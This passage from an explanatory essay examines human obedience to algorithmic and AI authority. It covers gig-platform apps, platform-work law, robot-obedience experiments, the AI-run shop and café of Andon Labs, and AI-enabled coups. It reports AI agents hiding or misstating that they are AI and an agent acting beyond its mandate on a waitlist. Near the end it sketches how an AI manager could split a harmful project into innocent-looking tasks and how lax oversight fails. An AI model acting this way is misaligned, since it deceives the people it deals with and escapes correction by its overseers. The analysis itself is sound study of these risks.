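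Companies sometimes describe these systems as though they had no part in them. Uber wrote the rules that turned demand into a fare, and it set the ordinary fares and changed them when it wished. Yet its founder, Travis Kalanick, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Kellogg and colleagues suggest that employers who describe such systems as fully automated may be deliberately understating their role, which leaves workers unsure where to direct complaints.

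Managers, too, can be unsure who is responsible. In the OECD survey, 28 percent of managers whose firms used these tools said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic. Milgram's participants often continued after the experimenter accepted responsibility, but in these firms instructions may go out without anyone having accepted it.

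Subcontracting can further separate the firm from its workers. In Germany, couriers may have contracts with an intermediary while a delivery platform organizes their work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) argues that prohibiting subcontracted labor in food delivery would help.

Companies put the software in a position of authority before it issued any instructions. They had to build the systems, attract workers and keep regulators from shutting them down, which took money and a good deal of persuasion, including advertisements that promised drivers freedom. After that, a fairly simple program could direct large numbers of people without convincing them that each instruction was sensible. The same may apply to more capable systems, such as the AI agents that some companies have tried out as store managers.

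### How workers resist

The simplest way for a driver to refuse is to quit. By Uber's own figures, only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Some probably never meant to stay, but this much turnover suggests that the app has less power over people who can earn a living elsewhere. It also means the company could tolerate many refusals as long as it kept recruiting, much as the restaurant caller could keep dialing.

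Drivers who stay have found ways to use the software's rules to their advantage. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport regularly switched off their apps at the same moment. The system registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to collect it. This works only if enough drivers join in, and a driver who stays online can take rides while the others wait. Uber tries to discourage drivers from manipulating surge prices. After a passenger accused one driver of canceling a trip to wait for a higher fare, Uber warned the driver that further complaints could lead to deactivation.

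Drivers try to influence their ratings. Some put up signs explaining that four stars is a bad score, hand out bottled water, or end a trip slightly early so that the passenger pays less. These tactics help the individual driver but don't change the rating system, and the driver pays for the water and earns less from the shortened trips.

Kellogg and colleagues call this kind of resistance "algoactivism" and include organized campaigns and lawsuits in it. Strikes put direct pressure on the firm. In January 2023, Amazon workers in Coventry, England, held the first formal strike at the company in Britain, mainly over pay. The next year, their union lost a ballot on official recognition by 28 votes.

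Software can also penalize workers for striking. Deliveroo's system in Italy ranked couriers partly by whether they turned up for shifts they had booked, and those with better rankings got first choice of future shifts. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this unlawfully penalized couriers who had missed work because they were ill or on strike. The system treated all absences alike, so it could penalize strikers without detecting a strike. A human manager could have excused these absences, though not every manager would have wanted to.

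Other courts have focused on the company behind the app. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for Glovo, a delivery platform, were employees, not freelancers. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. In 2026 a Milan court placed the Italian branches of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labor exploitation. The Dutch fine against Uber came six years after the complaint that led to it, which a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection regulator.

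### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The directive also prohibits platforms from using the software to process data on workers' emotional state or to put undue pressure on workers. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law will presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

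Under these rules, software may still choose who gets an offer, set the fare and calculate the rating, although workers have a right to an explanation. The final human decision could become a formality if one employee has to approve hundreds of deactivations a day. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight but doesn't say how long a person must spend on a case.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a report for the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Most platform workers in the EU therefore can't yet rely on national laws that fully implement the directive. They are still protected by the older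 General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and was the basis for the fine against Uber. That regulation also covers warehouse workers, whereas the directive applies only to work organized through digital platforms.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of workplaces, but it applies only to software that counts as AI, and many of these tools do not. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assign tasks based on workers' behavior, monitor their performance or help decide whether to dismiss them. Employers must tell workers before using such a system and arrange for people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states then backed a new date of December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the act has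 also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

In the United States, the rules depend largely on the state. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing, and has prohibited quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. These laws regulate the quotas but still allow employers to use software to track whether workers meet them.

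California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it assessed people against their colleagues' performance. That may be worse for a picker than a fixed quota, since the target can rise whenever other people speed up.

California's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even harmless tools.

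## Experiments in which a machine gives the orders

Gig drivers obey an app partly out of fear that it will close their accounts, so their compliance can't show whether people accept a machine's right to command them. In laboratory experiments, the machine usually can't punish anyone and participants can leave when they like. Many still do what a robot tells them, though in most direct comparisons more people have obeyed a human.

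### A robot in place of the professor

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened Polish version of Milgram's procedure, which ends at the tenth switch. A professor instructed half of the participants, and a humanoid robot instructed the other half. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, each group had 20 people, and the researchers had turned away anyone likely to know about Milgram's work. In both groups, 18 people pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

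Konrad Maj, who supervised the sessions, said that to the team's knowledge no earlier study had shown people willing to hurt someone on a robot's orders. The result supports the conclusion that people are willing to do this. It is much weaker evidence that they obey a robot as readily as a professor, because a large difference could have gone undetected in groups of 20.

With 18 of 20 people obeying, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70 to 97 percent. Newcombe's method, which combines the intervals for the two groups, gives a margin of about 21 percentage points for the difference between them. The true rate for the robot could therefore be up to 21 points below or above the professor's. For example, 90 percent of people might obey the professor and 69 percent the robot, in which case about three times as many would refuse the robot as the professor.

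A significance test would also not have detected a difference of that size. If only 12 of the 20 had obeyed the robot, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, would have given a p-value of .065, above the usual threshold of .05. The shortened procedure made a difference even harder to detect because nearly everyone reaches the tenth switch.

### Renaming files for a robot

At the University of Manitoba, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) used a very boring task instead of shocks. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, they asked participants to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand for up to 80 minutes. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The team told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. When someone tried to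 quit, the experimenter used up to four prods modeled on Milgram's, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data."

For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot, but participants were told that the engineering department was testing its advanced artificial intelligence.

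Eighty-six percent of participants obeyed the man for the full 80 minutes, and 46 percent obeyed the robot. These percentages are consistent with 14 people in the man's group and 13 in the robot's. If the groups were that small, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 65 percentage points, so participants were almost certainly more likely to obey the man, but the difference could have been small or very large.

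People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and many then went back to work. Some said afterward that they had thought it might be broken. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76 percent considered the robot a legitimate authority, although they found it hard to explain why. It also reports that participants complained more crudely to the robot than to the man, sometimes swearing at it. But when the robot announced that it was telling the lead researcher the session had ended, several people seemed uneasy or ashamed, and one apologized and begged it not to tell him. The researchers suggested that some participants had attributed the authority to a person rather than the robot, and a few had also realized that somebody was controlling it, so some of the 46 percent may have been obeying the researchers.

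Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended the study to other machines. Thirty-eight percent of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50 percent obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server. The robot's body and apparent autonomy made no detectable difference, though the groups were again small. The researchers thought obedience might depend more on how much authority people believed the robot had.

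*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) used the same file-renaming task in Poland with Pepper, another humanoid robot, and found a smaller gap. Sixty-three percent obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed a human. The robot version of Milgram's experiment could easily have missed a 12-point difference.

Participants also worked less hard for Pepper. According to SWPS University, they renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23. These figures don't fit together very well. At that speed, people who worked for the same length of time should have renamed about 72 percent fewer files, but they renamed only 37 percent fewer. A few people who had nearly stopped working may have raised the average time. In any case, someone who stays at the desk but barely works has obeyed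 only in part.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) measured obedience by how long people continued a task after they first tried to stop. Sixty people practiced finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, supposedly to prepare for a test. Whenever they asked to move on, a coach, either a human or one of two robots, urged them to keep practicing. By the fourth request, the coach told them that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. People kept going for an average of 21.5 minutes with the human and just under 10 minutes with either robot. Unlike the people renaming files for Pepper, they examined each image about as carefully for a robot as for a human.

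The researchers then repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy, who train in a strict chain of command. They added a humanoid robot about six feet tall, in case the earlier ones had been too small and cute to command respect. The cadets still complied with the human for much longer than with the robots.

People sometimes obey a machine as readily as a human. In an experiment that Schneeberger and colleagues published in 2019, either a virtual character on a screen or a human on a video call told people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. In each group, about 45 percent completed all 18.

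### Following a robot through smoke

Following a robot in a fire is more dangerous than spending a boring hour renaming files for one. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

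While the volunteers were completing a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot, now lit up in red, pointed toward an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. Robinette said that everyone followed the robot, however badly it had performed before the alarm.

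Participants doubted the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. (Science in Poland says that most people did so, but the institute says only "some".)

The researchers compared a robot that had worked properly with one that had not. No human guide took part, so the experiment can't support the claim in The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* According to the article, the researchers also considered several less worrying explanations. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that following it was part of the experiment.

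The robot's directions were also plausible, since a volunteer couldn't know whether the back exit was closer or whether the fire lay along the way they had come in. A machine built for evacuations might well have had better information. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people assumed the robot had more information than it did. If so, they resembled Hofling's nurses, who assumed that the doctor must know the dose was safe. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, but its authority was probably that of an expert, because following it didn't require anyone to go against their own judgment about which way was safe.

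### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

Experiments on office work have found more resistance to machines. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total and consistently found that people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than when they came from a human one. One explanation was that people saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor. The difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where participants had a financial incentive, so it doesn't depend entirely on what people say they would do when nothing is at stake.

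Across six experiments with 1,642 people, *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024) found much the same gap for ethical recommendations, which participants were less willing to follow from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The AI supervisor therefore seems to have had less influence in general, so people may not become more alert to wrongdoing when a machine proposes it.

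The 2024 paper attributes the gap to "evaluation apprehension", or worry about what the supervisor will think, which people felt less with an AI supervisor. Making the AI supervisor more humanlike increased compliance with its advice, whereas the Manitoba researchers found no such effect from changing a robot's body. A recommendation is easier to ignore than an order, so this research can explain only part of what happens when a supervisor insists.

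Experiments that describe an imaginary supervisor have other weaknesses. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) criticizes the common method of giving people a single hypothetical task with no real pay and a fake AI evaluation. People in such experiments never experience having the same AI system rate their work repeatedly. As the paper's title indicates, its participants accepted lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation. Accepting lower pay isn't the same as obeying an order, but the finding is a reason to doubt that people resist AI managers as much in practice as they do in hypothetical experiments.

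### Moral answers without an order

People may also follow a machine when it gives no orders. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026) reported an experiment in which 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. In another group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answer, most of them before the participant did. Two more groups heard recorded answers in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the voice gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

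The voice that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the confederates did, and the voice that gave only answers influenced them less. The paper's conformity scores, where lower means more conformity, were 1.12 for the confederates, 1.23 for the voice with reasons and 1.56 for the voice without them. The similarity between the first two is uncertain, because the data would also fit a true gap of 0.4 between them, nearly as large as the gap between the confederates and the voice without reasons.

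Participants answered aloud and then wrote down an answer privately. Among those who heard the confederates, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the voice that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the voice that gave none. The confederates often changed only what people were willing to say in front of others, which is conformity, while the voice that gave reasons seems to have changed what some people thought, which is persuasion. One participant who heard the voice without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and pointed out that a crowd might judge people.

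The confederates never gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether an AI system's reasons work better than a person's. It also doesn't measure obedience, because neither the confederates nor the voice had authority over the participants or told them what to answer.

The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment in which the robot Pepper tried to get people to change their answers in tests of attention and memory. Pepper was less persuasive when the researchers presented it as an authority figure than as a peer. As an authority, the robot controlled rewards and penalties, and participants may have resented that. People who resent a manager for this reason could be harder to persuade but still do the work, so the Toronto result is compatible with the obedience that robots got in Manitoba and Poland.

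### Why the results differ

The studies that found high obedience to robots differ from the supervisor experiments in several ways at once, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Physical presence probably increases obedience, since a robot in the room is harder to ignore than a supervisor in a written description, but it doesn't seem to be essential. In the radar experiment, people continued for an average of 15.6 minutes when the coach was beside them and 11.7 minutes when the coach appeared on video, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference between human and robot coaches was much larger. Schneeberger's virtual character had no body, but people obeyed it as much as they obeyed a human on a screen.

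The studies also differed in what people were told to do. Renaming files harms nobody, and leaving a smoky building is sensible. People who followed an unethical instruction at work had to accept that they were doing wrong, and they had no machine beside them that they could blame in front of others. But Grzyb and colleagues' participants gave what they took to be painful shocks, so a harmful act doesn't by itself make people defy a machine. These participants may have assumed that the university would not let a robot injure anyone, as Milgram's critics have suggested about his participants.

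People are also poor at predicting their own obedience, as Milgram's survey respondents and the nurses who answered Hofling's questionnaire showed. This alone can't explain why Lanz and colleagues found a gap between human and AI supervisors, since the same error would affect both groups. It could if people find it more embarrassing to admit they would obey a machine than a person. The experiment with a financial incentive makes that less likely.

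Most of the machines in these experiments could do very little by themselves. A hidden person controlled the robots in Manitoba and Georgia, the Polish robot kept strictly to a prepared pattern, and the robot coaches in the radar experiment ignored any question their scripts didn't cover. A supervisor built on a current language model could answer objections and remember what each worker had said before. This could raise obedience by making the supervisor more like a human manager. It could also lead people to argue with it and discover that its reasons are weak, which can't happen with a robot that only repeats "please continue". These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

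### Whether the authority belongs to the machine

In each of the laboratory studies, people from an institution recruited the participants, introduced the machine and gave it its role. The participant in Manitoba who begged the robot not to tell the lead researcher was evidently worried about the researcher's reaction. The institution doesn't have to be prestigious for people to obey. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, human experimenters got as much obedience outside a university as inside one.

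The best test would use the same robot twice, once with a person in charge publicly appointing it and once without. Milgram did roughly this with people, and participants obeyed a peer whom the experimenter had put in charge more than one who had taken charge himself. The evidence for machines is less direct. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an experiment in which each participant worked with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced the participant more. The Manitoba researchers found no effect of a robot's body or apparent independence, which also suggests that a robot's position matters more than its own characteristics.

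However, people usually obeyed a human more than a robot in the same position, which suggests that the institution did not supply all of the authority. Part of the human's advantage may come from the awkwardness of defying a person to his face and from worry about his opinion, rather than from a better right to command. People seem to worry less about a robot's opinion, which would also explain why they swore at it. They may also think that some powers shouldn't belong to a machine. The same 2025 paper cites research by Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them.

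The most plausible reading is that a machine gets most of its authority from the institution, and that a human in the same position adds social pressure that a machine can only partly imitate. This may also explain the results of an experiment in which Agrawal and Williams stationed a large robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60 percent of people followed its instructions, although nobody had told them that it had any right to give them. People could reasonably assume that whoever was in charge of the building had put the robot there.

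## AI systems that hold authority inside an institution

The robots in those experiments gave orders for an hour or two to volunteers who could walk out. Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, has managed a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and its staff. A similar agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by giving them real tools and money, set up both. The shop's staff legally work for Andon Labs, not Luna, which affects almost everything about Luna's authority over them.

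### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna, an AI store manager, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a telephone line and the card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

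Andon Labs had tried something smaller before. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents made all the business decisions and could ask Andon Labs to restock the machines or do other physical jobs for a fee, which made the agents more like customers than bosses.

At the shop, Luna hired people itself. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by telephone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI system only if they asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Some applicants may therefore not have known that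 an AI system was interviewing them. This was much less serious than imitating a chief executive, since the job and the pay were real, but applicants could accept the job before they had a chance to object to working for an AI system.

Andon Market's home page calls Luna the "Owner", and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the chief executive, though legally it is neither. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says that Andon Labs gave it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection from Andon Labs. Andon Labs says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgment alone, and that it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

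### How the staff responded

Most of what outsiders know about the staff comes from Andon Labs and a few journalists, and it can only be anecdotal because there are so few employees. Perrigo (2026) reported on the shop for Time in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. A Ukrainian summary of that article, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), quotes a worker who found the arrangement sickening but stayed because they needed a job. They also thought the AI industry had enough money to do anything, but that this didn't mean it should. The worker obeyed without endorsing the arrangement, but did so for pay, as many gig drivers do.

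Another incident shows how much a worker's duties can depend on the manager. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's division of digital psychiatry tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorized it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

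This employee seems to have had less freedom when Luna was offline than Milgram's participants had when the experimenter was out of the room. Selling a mug for cash would have done no harm and served the shop's purpose. But Luna and Andon Labs had given the employee no authority over money, so the sale had to wait until Luna came back.

Luna also made mistakes that its staff had to deal with. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. According to InternetUA, the shop lost almost $40,000 in about five months.

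### The dismissal

Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article from The Decoder, the handbook said that three unexplained late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and that further lateness would lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

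*What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that by then the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it took no action under the employee's contract. The employee also ignored some of Luna's instructions, left the sales floor without permission, and bought snacks with the company card.

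Andon Labs eventually intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and the company reported this in August 2026.

Luna was less independent than headlines about an AI system firing a human suggested. Andon Labs had pointed it to a rule about lateness and asked about an employee who was late three times out of four, so the answer was not much in doubt. Luna's part still mattered because it had written the rule that made the dismissal look fair. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company did not consider the decision unethical because Luna had stated the policy clearly.

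Petersson also thought that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and he did not take the episode as a sign that AI managers would be more ruthless. But InternetUA quotes him as warning that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

An employee disobeyed Luna, an AI manager, for months with little consequence. Luna may still have had real authority, since human managers put up with lateness too, and the employee might have been just as late for one of them. But the case shows that Andon Labs held the power to punish. Luna could write warnings, but the employee lost the job only after Andon Labs had taken an interest.

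### A café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers. PC Gamer reports that it also arranged utilities and permits efficiently. It was much worse at running a kitchen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It ordered far too much bread on some days and none on others, so the café sometimes had no sandwiches. It also often messaged the baristas when they were off duty.

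The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest things Mona had ordered. Few employees would do this to a human manager, and it fits the evidence that people worry less about a machine's opinion of them. But the baristas also knew they were part of a public experiment. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs as saying the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI system employs people. Mocking Mona helped answer that question, and staff had little reason to fear the consequences.

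They were able to correct Mona about the eggs because they knew the kitchen better than it did, much as the nurses who refused to give too much Valium knew the drug. They mocked Mona's purchases, but Mona kept making them.

### How an AI system could come to hold authority

The simplest way for an AI system to gain authority is for an owner or a government to openly give it a post, as Andon Labs did with Luna. The most prominent example is Diella, a virtual assistant that Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, presented as a minister in September 2025. He said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts. Opposition politicians called this unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he kept the legal authority, and he or a successor could take the role away. Andon Labs could remove Luna from its position more easily.

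An AI system can hold authority without a title if it controls the software that tells people what to do next. Apps already direct drivers and warehouse pickers this way, and the companies behind them can change the rules, sometimes because a court has forced them to. Access to a computer system can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The Next Web mentions an AI agent that removed a person from a gym's waiting list in Australia because the software interface allowed it. Nobody seems to have put the agent in charge of the list. The gym could presumably have blocked it, but only after someone noticed what it was doing.

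Advice can also work like an order if officials routinely approve it. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

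A human decision is a safeguard only if the officer has the time and information to disagree. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, but many officers presumably shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. Commanders can reject a recommendation, and the Pentagon can stop using Maven. If officers mostly approved what Maven proposed, it had considerable authority over who died, even though it had no right to command anyone.

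A person could also hold an office in name and let an AI system make the decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to govern as his chatbot advised, and lost in the primary. Miller was open about the plan, so voters could reject it. An official or chief executive who did this secretly would be much harder to stop, because nobody else would know that the AI was making the decisions. No such case seems to be well documented, but any that exist would probably have stayed secret.

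The last route to authority is a false identity. In the frauds that imitated executives, people ran the scheme and used AI to fake the voice or face. An AI system can also misrepresent itself without a criminal directing it. Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom with Andon Labs' help, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, though customers at an AI company were unlikely to believe it. Authority gained this way ends as soon as someone reaches the person being impersonated or finds out that no such person exists.

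Impostors can fool AI managers too. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes how Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had helped build into giving away its entire stock. The Next Web reports that even after improving Claudius, Anthropic found it worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Someone who deceives an AI manager could gain its authority over the staff, just as the restaurant caller gained Donna Summers's authority over Louise Ogborn. The staff would have no false identity to detect, because the instruction would really come from their manager.

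### The case that authority gets around a limit on persuasion

If no AI system ever becomes much more persuasive than a gifted politician, that would limit how many people it could win over to a cause. But a manager rarely has to do that. A painter whom Luna contacts through Yelp only has to agree to paint a wall, and an attendant only has to restock a shelf. They can help an AI system run a business even if they think it never should. The worker who found the arrangement sickening still turned up and did the job.

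This would be more worrying if the small tasks added up to something harmful. One employee might order a chemical, another might accept the delivery, and a third might book the courier, and each task would look routine. Nearly all of Milgram's participants stayed to the end when someone else worked the shock switches, and people who saw only a delivery note would have even less reason to stop. Kühl's account of organizations suggests that the employees wouldn't need to share a motive either.

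Human conspirators can divide up work in this way, but they usually need deputies who understand the plan and might talk. A capable AI system could supervise hundreds of people by itself and keep track of what each of them knew. This would take a better system than Luna, which couldn't keep track of its own staff schedule in San Francisco.

Somebody still has to put an AI system in charge, but that may take very little persuasion if people already want to do it. Andon Labs' founders wanted an AI system to run a shop before Luna existed. Other employers may want AI managers because they cost less, and Petersson expects AI systems to run whole companies eventually.

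The argument is weaker for harmful projects that can't be divided into innocent pieces. The massacre at Józefów, for example, required people to shoot the victims. Large payments usually need a second signature, and a courier may wonder why a gift shop is buying chemicals. Employees also talk to one another, and several puzzling instructions may make sense once people compare them. An AI system would have to give each person an ordinary-looking task and also keep them from working out how the tasks fit together.

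### The case that the authority is only borrowed

All of Luna's power came from things that Andon Labs could take back, such as the card, the email account and the telephone line. Luna could not complete a dismissal. If Luna and Andon Labs gave the staff opposite instructions, the staff would almost certainly obey Andon Labs, which pays them. Milgram's participants stopped obeying when the experimenters disagreed with each other. An AI manager is in a weaker position than either experimenter, because everyone knows who appointed it.

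Borrowed authority also extends only to requests that fit the role. A café manager's job includes ordering eggs and bread. If Mona had told the baristas to open customers' mail, its position as manager would have given them no reason to obey, and the request would have been startling enough for someone to report it. The frauds worked partly because paying money at a director's request was already normal.

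An AI manager also leaves records, which can give investigators better evidence than they usually have of workplace misconduct. A human boss can give an improper order in person and deny it afterward, but Luna and Mona sent many of their instructions in writing. Outsiders know from logs of Luna's conversations that Andon Labs had to prompt it before it recommended the dismissal.

This is a fair description of Luna and Mona, and a strong reason not to treat them as evidence that machines are taking control. But each of these protections depends on someone among the people who gave the AI its authority paying attention and objecting, and a complete log is little use if nobody reads it. Even Andon Labs, whose business is watching AI agents fail, stepped in only after the employee at Andon Market had been late many times. An employer who installs an AI manager to save money on supervision will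 probably watch less closely.

Taking the authority back may also become difficult. The shop could not sell anything while its manager, Luna, was offline. Andon Labs never expected to make a profit and could replace Luna without losing much. But a hospital whose AI system assigned every shift and ordered every drug might be unable to stop using it for even a day. The hospital would keep the legal right to revoke the system's authority, but might delay doing so until something went badly wrong.

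The power to revoke an AI system's authority also protects nobody if the people who hold that power like what the system is doing. An owner who wants staff to cut corners on safety has no reason to overrule an AI manager that tells them to.

### AI systems as obedient subordinates

A leader with bad intentions might prefer to replace all human staff with AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, stall or leak the plan. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader needs far fewer human helpers, which weakens one of the oldest protections against tyranny. The danger is greatest if the AI systems are loyal to one person, openly or secretly, or if only a small group has access to the most capable ones. This scenario requires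 no persuasion by the AI systems and less by the leader.

Human subordinates who refuse an order do not always prevent it from being carried out. At Józefów, Major Trapp had other men to use, so the massacre went ahead without those who refused. But refusal can be decisive when the people who refuse are hard to replace. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

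AI subordinates would behave more uniformly than soldiers do, because thousands of them might be copies of a single model. If one copy obeyed an illegal order, the others probably would too. This uniformity could also benefit the public, since a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse in every post at once, and its copies would not fear the contempt of comrades. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse such help and to check them for secret loyalties. This makes their argument strongest where the person giving the orders also controls the training.

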